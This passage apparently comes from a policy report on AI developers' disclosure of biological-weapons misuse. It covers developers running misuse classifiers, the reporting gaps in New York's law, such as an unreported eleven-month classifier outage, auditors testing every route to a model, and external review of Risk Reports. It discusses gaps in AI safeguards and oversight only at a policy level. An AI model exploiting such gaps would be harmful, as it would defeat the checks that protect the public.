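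Biological misuse is especially poorly documented. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in September that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. By then, several developers had been running classifiers against such misuse for a year or more. They may have found nothing worth reporting, kept their findings private, or told only the authorities.

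The new laws may not change this. New York's law would probably not require a company to report that a classifier had been off for eleven months if there was no known harm. An outside auditor could find such a gap by testing every route to the model instead of reading the description of its safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can order an external review of the Risk Reports but had not done so for the August edition.
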